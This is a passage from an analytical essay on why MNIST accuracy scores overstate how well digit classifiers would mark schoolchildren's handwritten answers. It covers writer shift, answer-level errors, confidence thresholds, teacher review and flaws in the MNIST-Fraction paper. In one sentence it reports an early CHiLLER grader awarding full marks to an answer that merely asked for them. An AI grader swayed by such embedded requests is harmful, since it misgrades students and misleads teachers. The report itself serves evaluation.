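The change also made the scores look much better. Grother did not test a mixed training set, but his matrix allows a rough estimate. When his classifier was trained and tested on the same group of writers, its error rate was 1.7% for one group and 3.8% for the other. A classifier that did as well on each half of a mixed test would have an error rate of about 2.75%. The same method had an error rate of 6.8% under NIST's original arrangement, so mixing the writers would more than halve the error rate without any improvement in the classifier.

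A school that buys a classifier trained on MNIST faces the same problem as NIST's 1992 participants. The developer trained it on the handwriting that was available, and the school will use it on other people's. Schools would have learned more from scores under NIST's original arrangement, which tested classifiers on a different group of writers from the one they were trained on, though even those scores would have covered only one change of writers.

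### Training on MNIST and testing elsewhere

Later researchers have tried MNIST-trained classifiers on digits written by other people. Seewald (2012) ran the most thorough of the older experiments, reported in *On the Brittleness of Handwritten Digit Recognition Models*. He used three sets of digits: MNIST, digits that the US Postal Service had scanned from envelopes, and digits written by university students who attended his lectures in 2005. He converted the other two sets to MNIST's format, matched their shades of grey to MNIST's and centred each digit by its centre of mass.

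The table shows his six classifiers that scored close to 0.99 on MNIST, all trained on the full 60,000 images. Some took the pixels as input, and others took a summary of the stroke directions in each part of the image.

| Classifier trained on MNIST | Error rate on MNIST | On postal digits | On university students' digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (polynomial), stroke directions | 0.47% | 4.43% | 8.07% |
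| Support vector machine (radial), stroke directions | 0.57% | 4.28% | 8.30% |
| Convolutional network, pixels | 0.74% | 3.48% | 8.24% |
| Support vector machine (polynomial), pixels | 1.27% | 11.56% | 16.20% |
| Nearest neighbour, stroke directions | 1.29% | 5.98% | 12.08% |
| Support vector machine (linear), stroke directions | 1.34% | 5.63% | 12.92% |

The accuracies all lie between 0.987 and 0.995 on MNIST and between 0.84 and 0.92 on the students' digits. The three best classifiers on MNIST are also the three best on both other sets, so the MNIST scores were of some use in choosing a method. But the polynomial support vector machine on pixels and the nearest-neighbour method differ by two errors on MNIST, while on postal digits one makes almost twice as many errors as the other.

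The test images came from only 17 students, so the network's 8.24% error rate is a rough estimate. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05 between digits by the same student, the Wilson interval runs from about 5.6% to 12%. Even the lower end is more than seven times the error rate on MNIST.

Grother's comparison also helps explain these losses. A convolutional network that Seewald trained on postal digits misclassified 3.08% of new postal digits, barely better than the 3.48% for the network trained on MNIST. Most of the rise in error on this set therefore seems to come from harder images. Hardt and Recht note that a fair number of the postal digits look unrecognisable even to people.

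A network trained on 1,893 of the students' digits, written by 19 students, misclassified 5.73% of the digits written by the other 17. Training on MNIST gave a worse result, even though it supplied more than 30 times as many images. Keysers cites a rule of thumb that ten times the data halves the error rate. By that rule, training on 60,000 digits from Seewald's students would have reduced the error rate to about 2%. If that is roughly right, about six of the eight percentage points of error after training on MNIST come from using its digits instead of the students'.

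Accuracy falls further on old documents. Kusetogullari, Yavariabdi and colleagues (2019) built ARDIS from 15,000 Swedish church records written by many priests in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. It contains 7,600 single digits and comes in several versions, including noisy crops, digits on a clean background and digits in MNIST's own format. A convolutional network trained on MNIST scored only 58.80% on these digits. This result shows how far accuracy can fall even when the task is nominally still to recognize ten handwritten digits, but it is weak evidence of how a classifier would perform on school worksheets, because schools won't use one to read old church records.

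### The same script on different paper

*Kannada-MNIST* (Prabhu, 2019) introduces a dataset of the digits used with Kannada, a language of southern India. The digits are not MNIST's, but the way Prabhu collected them shows how the score falls as conditions change. Sixty-five volunteers in Bangalore each filled a large sheet with 1,280 digits. When Prabhu split the digits at random, a convolutional network scored above 99%, as on MNIST. Accuracy dropped to about 97% when he trained on 47 volunteers and tested on eight others, chosen because their digits looked hardest.

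For a second test set, eight volunteers in California wrote 10,240 digits on smaller, squared paper, and Prabhu used a different scanner. The network trained on the Bangalore digits scored 76% on these. Many of the Californians were seeing Kannada digits for the first time, which may explain part of the drop. It can't explain why the network recognised only 61% of their zeros, compared with 91% in the main test, because the Kannada zero is the same as the ordinary 0, which they all knew how to write. Prabhu reports that smudges and pieces of the grid appeared in the images, and the smaller paper and the scanner settings may have mattered too.

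His work also includes a direct test of MNIST on new writers. To check the quality of the scans, he ran a network with 99.4% accuracy on MNIST over the Bangalore volunteers' zeros. It recognised 94.3% of those by the 47 training writers and 82.5% of those by the eight test writers. He had chosen the eight partly for their low scores on this check, so the lower figure exaggerates the problem. But even for the 47 training writers, the network misread more than one zero in 20, and zeros are usually among the easiest digits.

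### Poor scans and deliberate damage

Poor paper and scanning can also make digits harder to classify, even for a classifier trained on such digits. *From isolated handwritten characters to fields recognition* (Kermorvant, Bianne and colleagues, 2009) compared three methods on MNIST and on digits from Italian tax forms, some of them faxed. The researchers retrained each method on the tax forms, so the comparison tests how hard those digits are to classify, not how well a classifier trained on MNIST would read them.

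| Method | Error rate on MNIST | On tax forms, 60,000 training digits | On tax forms, about 240,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.88% | 2.27% | 1.14% |
| Support vector machine | 1.43% | 9.67% | 5.12% |
| Nearest neighbours, allowing for distortion | 0.86% | 11.57% | Not tested |

The nearest-neighbour method and the convolutional network were level on MNIST, but on the forms one made five times as many errors as the other. QMNIST's new digits, which came from the same clean source as MNIST's, had left the ranking of the methods almost unchanged. The results on the forms may even be too favourable, because some of the tax codes were printed by machine and because Kermorvant and colleagues split the digits at random. Each form's code has seven digits, so digits from one form could end up in both the training and test sets.

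Researchers can measure the effect of a single change by deliberately damaging MNIST's test images. *MNIST-C* (2019) applies 15 kinds of damage, including blur, fog, rotation, spatter, and added zigzags and dotted lines. A plain convolutional network scored 99.22% on the clean images, 98.26% with shot noise (random speckle) and 97.68% after shearing, which slants the digit. Its error rate roughly doubled with the speckle and tripled with the slant. Two networks trained to resist deliberately misleading images did slightly worse than the plain one on slanted digits, so their robustness to one kind of change did not carry over to another.

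This method keeps the writers and the labels the same, so only the change it introduces can explain the extra errors. For the same reason, it cannot show how well a classifier recognizes a new letterform.

Much recent work on distribution shift still relies on the old MNIST digits. *RECAP* (2026) trains on clean MNIST images and tests on copies damaged in 15 ways, at five levels of severity. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses MNIST, the postal digits and photographs of house numbers. Neither paper adds evidence about how classifiers handle the handwriting of people who learned to write more recently.

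### How much of the loss is avoidable

A defender of MNIST could object that these tests are unfair because church records and faxed tax forms are extreme cases, and some of the other failures may come from careless image preparation that a competent developer would fix.

The objection is convincing for at least one result. Chen (2023), in *Improvement of Performance Related to Cross Dataset Handwritten Recognition*, trained a network that scored 99.29% on MNIST but only 11.89% on 286 digit images from the internet, where guessing would give about 10%. Chen describes resizing the images and rescaling their pixel values, but doesn't mention centring the digits or reversing light and dark. MNIST uses high pixel values for ink and low ones for background, the reverse of a normal picture of ink on paper, so without that reversal the network would have received such pictures as negatives. Whether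 or not this happened, a score this close to guessing is weak evidence about handwriting.

Seewald's experience shows how much the preparation can matter, and how hard it is to get right by eye. Adjusting the shades of grey in his students' digits reduced the MNIST-trained network's errors by almost a third, even though the adjusted digits looked less like MNIST to him. The digits were also 12.5% narrower than MNIST's, but when he also corrected the width, the error rate rose almost to its original level.

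Even after the adjustment that worked, the network's error rate on the students' digits was more than ten times its rate on MNIST. In Grother's comparison, the error rate quadrupled from 1.7% to 6.8% even though both groups were Americans of about 1990 who had filled in versions of the same form, and NIST had processed all the digits. A present-day class is likely to differ from MNIST's writers in more ways than Grother's two groups differed from each other.

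Training on some of the new digits usually helps more than adjusting the images. The table compares these remedies. Its figure for results before Seewald's grey adjustment is an estimate based on his description.

| Remedy | Error rate before | After | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodak: add crossed sevens to the census digits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 14% |
| Grother: train on students instead of census workers | 6.8% | 3.8% | 44% |
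| Seewald: adjust the shades of grey | about 13% | 8.7% | almost a third |
| Seewald: train on 1,893 student digits and 1,893 from MNIST, instead of 60,000 from MNIST | 8.2% | 4.0% | 51% |
| Kermorvant and colleagues: four times as many tax-form digits | 2.3% | 1.1% | 50% |
| Chen: retrain the last two layers on half of the web images | 88.1% | 61.5% | 30% |

Seewald's mixed training set is the most encouraging case for a school. Training on digits from 19 students and an equal number from MNIST halved the errors on digits by 17 other students from the same course, even though the training set was one-sixteenth the size of MNIST. Combining MNIST with unrelated postal digits did not work as well. The error rate on the students' digits was 11.85%, although Seewald had again cut MNIST down to the size of the smaller set, which may have made the result worse.

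Chen retrained the network on very few images. It then classified 99.3% of those images correctly but only 38.46% of the rest, so it had largely memorised the examples.

Sunbird Saral's *ML Model Accuracy/Results*, an undated log for a tool that reads handwriting from paper forms, records a digit model that scored 99.9% on its developers' own data, 60% on NIST digits and 97.7% on about 50 samples from actual use. A school that judged the model by its NIST score would have rejected it, perhaps wrongly, though 50 samples are too few to be sure. Accuracy rose to 96.4% after the developers added the misread NIST digits to the training data, but it is unclear from the log whether they kept those digits out of the new test. According to the log, the remaining errors generally involve digits written in the corner of a box. Better cropping and centring might correct these.

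None of these experiments measures the loss of accuracy on children's handwriting. NIST's students were in high school and Seewald's were at university. *Introducing a new high-resolution handwritten digits data set with writer characteristics* (2020) records the handedness, schooling and language of 97 writers, which would let researchers see which writers a shift affects most, but 77 of the 97 had a university degree. A published test of an MNIST-trained classifier on young children's digits is hard to find, so even the approximate loss for a primary school is unknown.

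## From single digits to a student's answer

Suppose a classifier keeps an accuracy of 0.99 on digits written by a new class of students. The teacher still has to mark whole answers, and one wrong digit is enough to turn 408 into 403. The classifier therefore misreads a larger share of answers than of digits, and how much harm this does depends on which students wrote the misread answers.

### From digits to answers

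Let e be the error rate per digit. If errors are independent of one another, the classifier reads all k digits of an answer correctly with probability (1 − e)ᵏ, so

probability of misreading the answer = 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

At a per-digit error rate of 1%, the classifier has a 3.0% chance of misreading a three-digit answer. If a student writes 20 such answers, or 60 digits, the classifier has a 45% chance (1 − 0.99⁶⁰) of misreading at least one digit. In a class of 30, it would misread about 18 of the 600 answers, and 13 or 14 students would have at least one answer misread.

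| Error rate per digit | Three-digit answers misread | Students with at least one misread answer in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 6% |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 26% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 45% |
| 4% | 11.5% | 91% |
| 8% | 22.1% | 99% |

The error rate in the last row is close to that of Seewald's MNIST-trained network on university students' digits. Limiting the affected students to one in 20 would require an error rate per digit below 0.09%, the lowest published rate on MNIST itself.

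### When errors gather on a few students

Errors on digits by the same writer tend to occur together, which is also why such digits add less information to a test set. Suppose that the classifier misreads 0.3% of the digits by nine students in ten and 7.3% of the digits by the tenth, whose writing is hard to read. The average is still 1%. (The intraclass correlation works out at about 0.045.)

| | Same error rate for everyone | Errors concentrated on one student in ten |
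|---|---|---|
| Answers misread | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Students with at least one misread answer | 45% | 25% |
| Misread answers per student, hard-to-read writing | 0.6 of 20 | 4.1 of 20 |
| Misread answers per student, everyone else | 0.6 of 20 | 0.2 of 20 |

Fewer students are affected, but in a class of 30, three would each have about four answers misread. Even if they answered everything correctly, their handwriting would reduce their score to about 16 out of 20. The accuracy per digit is 0.99 in both columns, so a school cannot tell from it which situation it is in. QMNIST records who wrote each digit, so researchers could measure the effect for MNIST's writers, but according to Wagstaff, whether some of them are harder to read was still an open question in 2025.

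Errors can also cluster within an answer. Wilson, Geist and colleagues (1996) point out in *Design, Integration, and Evaluation of Form-Based Handprint and OCR Systems* that two systems with the same error rate per character can get different numbers of answers wrong, because one makes more of its errors in neighbouring characters. If a program splits 47 in the wrong place and misreads both digits, it makes two digit errors but gets only one answer wrong.

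### Numbers written by one person

Wagstaff's single-writer postcodes, cheque amounts and times of day let us test the formula. She trained several classifiers on MNIST and had them label each digit separately. The table compares their errors on 10,000 five-digit postcodes with the errors the formula predicts from their MNIST scores.

| Classifier | Error rate per MNIST digit | Postcode errors predicted | Postcode errors observed | Detectable | Undetectable |
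|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 200 trees | 2.89% | 13.6% | 10.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| Support vector machine | 2.07% | 9.9% | 7.0% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| Convolutional network, 3 layers | 1.40% | 6.8% | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Convolutional network, 7 layers | 0.83% | 4.1% | 2.99% | 1.48% | 1.51% |

The best network misread 3.6 times as many postcodes as single digits, but fewer than the formula predicts. Wagstaff suggests the mix of digits partly explains this. Her postcodes contain more zeros, threes, fours and fives than MNIST's test set and fewer eights and nines, and classifiers find some digits harder than others.

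Clustering of errors by writer must also help, but probably not enough. With the intraclass correlation from the class example, it would lower the predicted 4.1% by only about 0.3 percentage points.

A third likely cause is the mix of writers. Wagstaff drew her postcodes from about 1,790 test writers, about 250 (14%) of them students, whereas students wrote half of MNIST's test images. If the network's error rate on students' digits is four times its rate on census workers' digits, the smaller share of students alone would lower the average from 0.83% to about 0.5%. An average of 0.6% would explain the observed result. A school might not do better than the formula, because everyone in a class is a student.

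The last two columns of the table separate errors that a program could catch from those it could not. Only 37,988 of the 100,000 possible five-digit numbers are real postcodes, so a program can detect an error when the classifier outputs any of the others. About half of the best network's postcode errors were detectable in this way. Almost no errors in cheque amounts are, because the only impossible amounts begin with an unnecessary zero. The same network misread 3.32% of the cheques, and the error was detectable in only 0.06% of all cheques.

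Misread digits are harder to detect in arithmetic answers, as in cheque amounts, than in postcodes. If a student correctly writes 56 and the classifier outputs 50, the 50 doesn't look like a misreading, because students do give wrong answers. A program could use the correct answer as a hint, but it would then be more likely to misread another student's 50 as 56.

The unit of measurement can also change which classifier looks best. The seven-layer network misread the fewest cheques, but a five-layer network had the smallest total error in dollars. Wagstaff also compared error rates on postcodes by region, using the first two digits to identify the region. The seven-layer network was best overall, but in the region she labels Colorado and Wyoming, its error rate was 5 percentage points higher than the support vector machine's. In Puerto Rico, the support vector machine's error rate was 11 points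 higher than the network's.

These regional figures are rough. A region has only about 100 test postcodes on average, so a difference of 5 points is about five postcodes. Wagstaff assigned the writers at random, so apart from chance, the differences come from the digits in each region's codes, not from how people in Wyoming or any other region write. The equivalent on a worksheet would be a question whose answer happens to contain the digits that a classifier misreads most often.

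### Finding the digits on the page

Wagstaff's numbers consist of digits that NIST had already cut out, so her error rates leave out everything that happens before classification. Wilson and colleagues describe a complete system that NIST built to read its own handwriting forms, which have a printed box for each number. Before classifying anything, the program has to do the following:

1. Align the page. It estimates how far the scan is tilted and rotates it back, then finds the longest printed lines and shifts the page until they match a stored template.
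2. Cut out each answer box at the position given in the template.
3. Remove the sides of the box. A black pixel can belong to the box, the handwriting or both, so the program checks the thickness of the line and keeps the ink where a pen stroke seems to cross it.
4. Separate the digits. It groups the remaining ink into connected pieces, then uses the thickness of the strokes and the height of the characters to decide which pieces to join and which to split.

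The last step is difficult because a connected piece of ink is often not exactly one digit. The top of a 5 may be detached, and two digits that touch form a single piece. A mistake here can change how many digits the number has. If the program loses the 0 in 105, the answer becomes 15, even if the classifier labels the 1 and the 5 correctly.

On all 3,669 forms, the system got 96.3% of the digits right but only 86.0% of the complete numbers. For the high school students, the figures were 93.7% and 77.5%. If errors had been independent, only about 84% of all the numbers and 75% of the students' would have been right, so the errors show some clustering here too. Current software would do better than this 1996 system, but the system made errors in more than a fifth of the students' numbers even though the form had boxes in known positions.

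Wilson and colleagues also ran an older version of the system on 2,100 of the forms. On these, the newer version raised the share of digits read correctly from 93.1% to 96.6%, and the share of numbers read correctly from 79.9% to 87.0%. They attribute the improvement mainly to better separation of the digits, because the two classifiers were about equally accurate. The older version also failed to align 33 forms, mostly because people had written outside the boxes.

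In a comparison of two commercial programs on forms filled in by 700 people, the newer program made about half as many errors as the older one on clean digits. Including badly aligned boxes and other problem images removed most of that advantage, because page handling then caused most of the errors. Four people had also written their digits one box too early, with 1 under the printed 0, 2 under the 1 and so on, so their results would be wrong even if a classifier labeled every digit correctly.

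In 1994, NIST held a second conference, where systems had to read whole handwritten answers about people's jobs on census forms. Between 40% and 80% of the answers contained an error, compared with 8.5% for human typists. The answers were words, and handwritten letters are harder to separate than digits. But many of the same organisations had taken part in 1992, and Wilson and colleagues found no correlation between their error rates on isolated characters and on these answers. This is direct evidence against using a single-character score to choose a system for reading pages.

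Ruled lines and corrections on school paper can also cause errors. A program that removes ruled lines may remove a minus sign or a fraction bar too, but if it leaves them in, the classifier may receive a 1 with a line under it. Erased pencil leaves a faint trace. If the program treats faint marks as ink, it may read the old digit along with the new one, but if it ignores them, it may miss the work of a student who presses lightly. A digit written over another can be unclear even to people, so the correct label can be hard to determine. Published error rates for erasures on school worksheets are hard to find.

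Good design can avoid some of this. In the system from *Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* (2026), students write single letters in an answer table, so the system only has to crop known regions of the page. The paper describes its recognition as good enough to run unattended. Free-form work is still harder. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), which tested language models on calculus quizzes, reports that misread handwriting was a major source of failure.

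### When the image is not a digit

Some marks that reach the classifier will not be digits. A student may write x = 7, add "cm", or cross out a first attempt, and the classifier will still label each of these marks as a digit. MNIST's preprocessing would enlarge a minus sign to 20 pixels wide, and the classifier might then read −4 as a two-digit number.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) tested whether a network with a 0.51% error rate on MNIST is unsure when an image is not a digit. Confidence here is the highest of the ten softmax values. The last column uses the confidence threshold that accepts 95% of real digits.

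| Images | Average confidence | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.991 | 95% |
| Handwritten letters (EMNIST) | 0.821 | 37.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 0.654 | 12.1% |
| Smoothed random noise | 0.463 | 0.0% |

So the threshold rejects one real digit in 20 and still accepts more than a third of the letters. Some of these letters, such as O and l, are easy to mistake for digits, but other experiments suggest that resemblance is only part of the explanation. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), an MNIST network had an average confidence of 92% on printed letters in various typefaces. *Safer Classification by Synthesis* (2017) mixed MNIST digits with characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The network's confidence was at its maximum for 5,644 images, including 343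 Omniglot characters that did not resemble any digit. A threshold high enough to reject these characters would have rejected every image.

Developers can train a network to be less sure of such images. When the 2018 study did this with random noise, the share of clothing images accepted fell from 12.1% to 0.3%. The share of letters fell only from 37.4% to 31.3%, probably because letters are made of the same kinds of strokes as digits. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) used a stricter training method and got low confidence on most letters. Average confidence was highest for i and l, which look like a 1, but it was also surprisingly high for y, a common letter in algebra. None of these experiments measured confidence on crossed-out digits or minus signs. A developer would have to collect examples of those from real worksheets.

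### Confidence as a probability

Confidence is most useful when it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the classifier is right. Of all the digits labelled with a confidence of 0.9, nine in ten should be correct. A common way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's ten raw scores z by a constant T before the softmax step:

confidence in digit i = exp(zᵢ/T) / [ exp(z₀/T) + … + exp(z₉/T) ]

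If the score for 4 is three units above the score for 9 and the other digits' scores are much lower, the confidence in 4 is 0.95 with T = 1 and 0.82 with T = 2. Changing T doesn't change which score is largest, so the label stays the same. Developers choose T using labelled images that they did not use for training.

A calibration check applies only to the kind of images it used. The 2018 network's average confidence was 0.991 on MNIST digits, close to its accuracy of 0.995, but it was still 0.82 on letters, for which no digit label can be correct. The study also proves that networks of this common type can be extremely confident about inputs far from their training data, and that temperature scaling cannot prevent this.

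Marking a student's answer requires a confidence for the whole answer. Wilson and colleagues recommend multiplying the confidences of the digits, so 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60 give 0.59. They warn that the product is a very poor guide unless the developer has first converted the confidences into realistic probabilities. The product also doesn't reflect some errors. If the program has lost the 0 in 105, for example, the confidences for 1 and 5 may both be high.

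### Passing doubtful answers to a teacher

With a reject option, the program accepts a result only if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the image to a person. A higher threshold leaves fewer errors among the accepted results but gives the person more to read. If confidence identified errors perfectly, a program with a 3.5% error rate could reject exactly the digits it misread and make no errors on the rest. Rejecting digits would not change the error rate on the rest if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

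The systems at the 1992 conference were somewhere in between. Wilkinson and colleagues found that most of their results closely followed one formula. If r is the share of digits rejected, e₀ the error rate without rejection, and e_min and r₀ constants fitted to each system, then

error rate on accepted digits = [ e_min + (e₀ − e_min) × exp(−r/r₀) ] / (1 − r)

The table applies it to AEG's system and to the one from OCR Systems, which had the lowest error rate of any system when it had to label every digit.

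| Share of digits rejected | AEG | OCR Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 0.7% | 1.5% |

After rejecting a tenth of the digits, AEG's system had half the error rate of the conference's most accurate one. The confidence values from OCR Systems hardly distinguished its errors from its correct labels. A school that plans to have a teacher check doubtful cases could therefore choose the wrong system by looking only at accuracy.

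These figures are again per digit. Without rejection, about 10% of three-digit answers would contain a misread digit at AEG's error rate. Rejecting a tenth of the digits would reduce this to about 2% of the accepted answers. But if the rejected digits were spread at random, 27% of all answers would contain at least one rejected digit and need a teacher. Only about three in ten rejected digits would be errors.

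Recent grading systems apply the same idea to whole answers. *CHiL(L)Grader* (Raikote, Randl and colleagues, 2026) used temperature scaling on a language model that marks typed short answers. The system marked 35% to 65% of the answers automatically, with agreement that the paper equates with expert quality, and left the rest to people. In *CHiLLER* (2026), a related system passed 29 of 180 answers to the teacher. Those 29 included nine of the 12 answers that it had mismarked by at least two points, and the other three were among the 151 it accepted. An earlier version, not yet adapted well enough to the teacher's marking, had given full marks with maximum confidence to an answer that was only a request for full marks.

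The results are similar for handwritten work. *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments* (2026) found that accepting every high-confidence mark without a warning flag would cover 1,724 of 1,898 question parts, but 87 of these marks (5%) differed from the official mark by more than one point. Confidence scores help to find errors in all three studies, but a teacher who reads only the doubtful answers will miss some errors.

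Wilson and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold on a representative sample of the real work, separate from the training data, and rechecking it from time to time. A threshold set on MNIST's test images would probably accept too many errors on worksheets, for the same reasons that the error rate rises there.

### Which mistakes cost more

A reading error can cause a program to mark a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The first is much more common, because the program will mark a right answer wrong if the classifier misreads any digit, but will mark a wrong answer right only if the classifier misreads each incorrect digit as the correct one.

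If the same class of 30 gives 600 three-digit answers, 80% of them right, and the program misreads 1% of digits, it would mark about 14 of the 480 right answers wrong. It would mark at most about one of the 120 wrong answers right, even if each differed from the correct answer in a single digit.

A simple safeguard is to have the teacher check every answer the program marks wrong. In the example, the teacher would read about 134 answers, or 22% of the total, and could correct all 14 unfair marks. *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam* (2025) similarly sends every answer with a low AI score to a person, because earlier studies had found that AI graders mark correct work wrong more often than they mark incorrect work right.

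*Towards Fully Automated Exam Grading* leaves this check to the students. The system emails them their marked exams and asks them to reply only if a mistake would lower their grade. The paper accepts that wrong answers will occasionally be marked right, since this favours the student. That may be reasonable for university exams, but a young child is less likely to notice an unfair mark or complain about it.

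In practice work, marking a wrong answer right may do more harm than marking a right answer wrong. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied students who explained computer code in plain English and received automatic feedback. Students learned less when the program marked their wrong answers right, largely because they did not notice the mistake. Many skimmed or skipped the explanation once they saw they had been marked right, and stronger students noticed such errors less often than weaker ones. Marking right answers wrong reduced learning among students who took part through a survey but not among those interviewed, perhaps because the interviewees had to think aloud about the feedback. These were university students writing sentences, so the results may not apply to children doing arithmetic.

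Teachers may also fail to correct the program. In an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, teachers were more likely to leave an unfairly harsh grade in place if they believed an AI, rather than another teacher, had given it (Monash University, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*). This weakens the safeguard of checking every answer marked wrong, because the check only helps if the teacher overrules harsh marks. When two programs disagreed, Wilson and colleagues had a person decide, showing them the whole handwritten answer for context but hiding both programs' readings. A school could take a similar precaution by letting the teacher read each answer before seeing the program's mark.

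## A worked case: the MNIST-Fraction dataset

Ahadian and colleagues presented MNIST-Fraction in April 2024 in the short-paper session of ACM Southeast, a regional computing conference. They point out that good datasets of handwritten mathematics are scarce and offer a way to make one with little effort. They also use scores of 0.99 to argue for uses in schools, including automated grading, and that argument depends on all three premises.

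### Making a fraction from digits

The program takes an MNIST image for each digit of the numerator and denominator, plus an image of a 1 to serve as the bar. It then builds the fraction as follows:

1. It resizes the 1 so that the finished bar will span the width of the fraction.
2. It swaps the rows and columns of the resized 1, so that the upright stroke lies flat.
3. It puts the numerator above the bar and the denominator below.
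4. It inverts the colours to get black digits on a white background, like ink on paper.
5. It pastes the result into a larger frame, with varied alignment and spacing.

The labels come from the digits the program used, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The numerator and denominator each have one or two digits, and the numerator never has more digits than the denominator. The printed algorithm draws digits only from 1 to 9. If the two-digit denominators follow the same rule, the dataset contains no tenths.

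Ahadian and colleagues trained an ordinary convolutional network on 72,159 images from the dataset, each 56 by 56 pixels. There are 11 classes, one for each digit and one for fractions. They report 0.99 for accuracy, macro F1 and weighted F1, and figures of 0.99 or 1.00 for most individual classes. However, they describe the network's last layer as made for "binary classification", a choice between two classes, which doesn't fit a task with 11. Perhaps they trained one network to tell fractions from other images and another to label digits, but they don't say so.

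### The comparison with MNIST

Ahadian and colleagues also tested simpler classifiers, using 44 combinations of method and settings, and compared the results with scores on MNIST. On MNIST-Fraction, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, scored 0.967, and the best support vector machine scored 0.985.

The MNIST scores seem to come from an older paper, *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017), which tested many classifiers on both its own clothing images and MNIST. All 44 MNIST scores in the later table match scores in *Fashion-MNIST* to three decimal places. Here are seven of them.

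| Classifier and setting | MNIST-Fraction | MNIST, according to Ahadian and colleagues | MNIST, according to Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, depth 50, entropy | 0.967 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| Support vector machine (radial), C = 10, gamma "scale" | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.973 (gamma not given) |
| The same, gamma "auto" | 0.963 | 0.973 | 0.973 (gamma not given) |
| Extra trees, depth 50, entropy | 0.970 | 0.847 | 0.847 |
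| Naive Bayes | 0.641 | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| Passive-aggressive, C = 10 | 0.867 | 0.875 | 0.880 |
| Passive-aggressive, C = 100 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.875 |

New runs could reproduce some of these numbers but are unlikely to reproduce all of them. Gamma controls how far the influence of each training image reaches, and changing it moved the support vector machine's score on MNIST-Fraction by 0.022. In the MNIST column, the score stays at 0.973, as it would if someone had used one old result for both rows. The naive Bayes setting is for 11 equally common classes, but MNIST has only ten. For the passive-aggressive linear classifier, Xiao and colleagues list the settings in the order 1, 100, 10. The later table has the same three scores in the same order, but lists the settings as 1, 10, 100. Both papers also use the same words to describe the procedure of five repetitions with reshuffled training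 data.

Researchers often reuse published scores for comparison, which is fine if they name the source, but Ahadian and colleagues' reference list doesn't include *Fashion-MNIST*. The match is not evidence against the MNIST-Fraction column, which has no counterpart in the older paper, or against the network's 0.99, which doesn't depend on the comparison.

The comparison with MNIST is hard to use. For extra trees, Xiao and colleagues list a setting that belongs to a single randomised tree, while a score of 0.970 seems to come from a whole forest. The gap of 12 percentage points may therefore have little to do with the images. Fractions seem easier than MNIST for the support vector machine, which scored 0.985 against 0.973. But Wagstaff got 0.979 on MNIST with gamma set to "scale", and Yadav and Bottou's support vector machine got 0.985.

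Ahadian and colleagues conclude that their dataset can handle more complex scenarios than MNIST. Even if the table's figures are correct, they only weakly support this, because 23 of the 44 combinations score higher on MNIST-Fraction and 21 score lower. If simple methods do about as well on fractions as on single digits, the new benchmark is probably close to saturated too.

### Premise 1: is 0.99 a sound estimate?

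Ahadian and colleagues randomly split the images into training (70%), validation (15%) and test (15%) sets. They kept the class proportions equal across the three sets and fixed the random seed so that rerunning the program would give the same split.

The paper doesn't give the size of its test set. If the 72,159 images are the 70% used for training, the test set has about 15,500 images, and if they are the whole dataset, it has about 10,800. Either is large enough that, if the images are independent, the 95% interval for an error rate of 1% would be no wider than ±0.2 percentage points. Rounding adds more uncertainty, since a reported accuracy of 0.99 could mean any error rate from 0.5% to 1.5%.

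More seriously, Ahadian and colleagues don't say whether they separated the source digits, or the writers, before assembling the fractions. They describe splitting the finished dataset, and MNIST's files don't record who wrote each digit. An earlier paper, *Segmentation-Free Approaches for Handwritten Numeral String Recognition* (2018), describes building strings of two to four touching digits from NIST's collection, with different writers for training, validation and testing.

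If all 72,159 training images were two-digit fractions, with digits drawn at random from the whole of MNIST, each MNIST digit would appear in about two training fractions on average. Nearly nine in ten of the digits in the test fractions would then also be in the training set. The real proportion could be much lower, because some of the images may be single digits and the dataset's makers may have used different MNIST digits for training and testing without saying so.

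So leakage is possible, but nobody has shown that it happened. There is some evidence against the simplest form, exact copies of test images in the training set. Ahadian and colleagues ran the nearest-neighbour method with equal votes and with votes weighted by closeness. In the weighted version, an exact copy would be at distance zero and would decide the label alone, so if many test images had copies, weighting should help a lot. It raised the accuracy only from 0.967 to 0.968 with five neighbours, and from 0.970 to 0.971 with nine. This doesn't rule out copies shifted by a pixel, shared writers, or digits that reappear in different fractions.

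Nor does a score of 0.99 need leakage to explain it, since ordinary networks score that high on MNIST's official test set.

The augmentation is mild, limited to zooming and shifting the image sideways or up and down, with sideways shifts of at most 5%, or about three pixels. Ahadian and colleagues don't say whether they did this before or after splitting the data. They used Keras's ImageDataGenerator, which usually alters images as it feeds them to the network during training, so the test images may well have been left unchanged. They were also considering rotations and flips. Flipping a fraction upside down would be a mistake, because it swaps the numerator and the denominator.

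### Premise 2: does the benchmark resemble students' work?

The digits in MNIST-Fraction come from MNIST, so the same census workers and high school students wrote them in about 1990. Each fraction also probably mixes digits by different people, whereas a student writes the whole fraction. In both respects the dataset differs from the "real-world scenarios" that Ahadian and colleagues say they designed it to "closely mimic".

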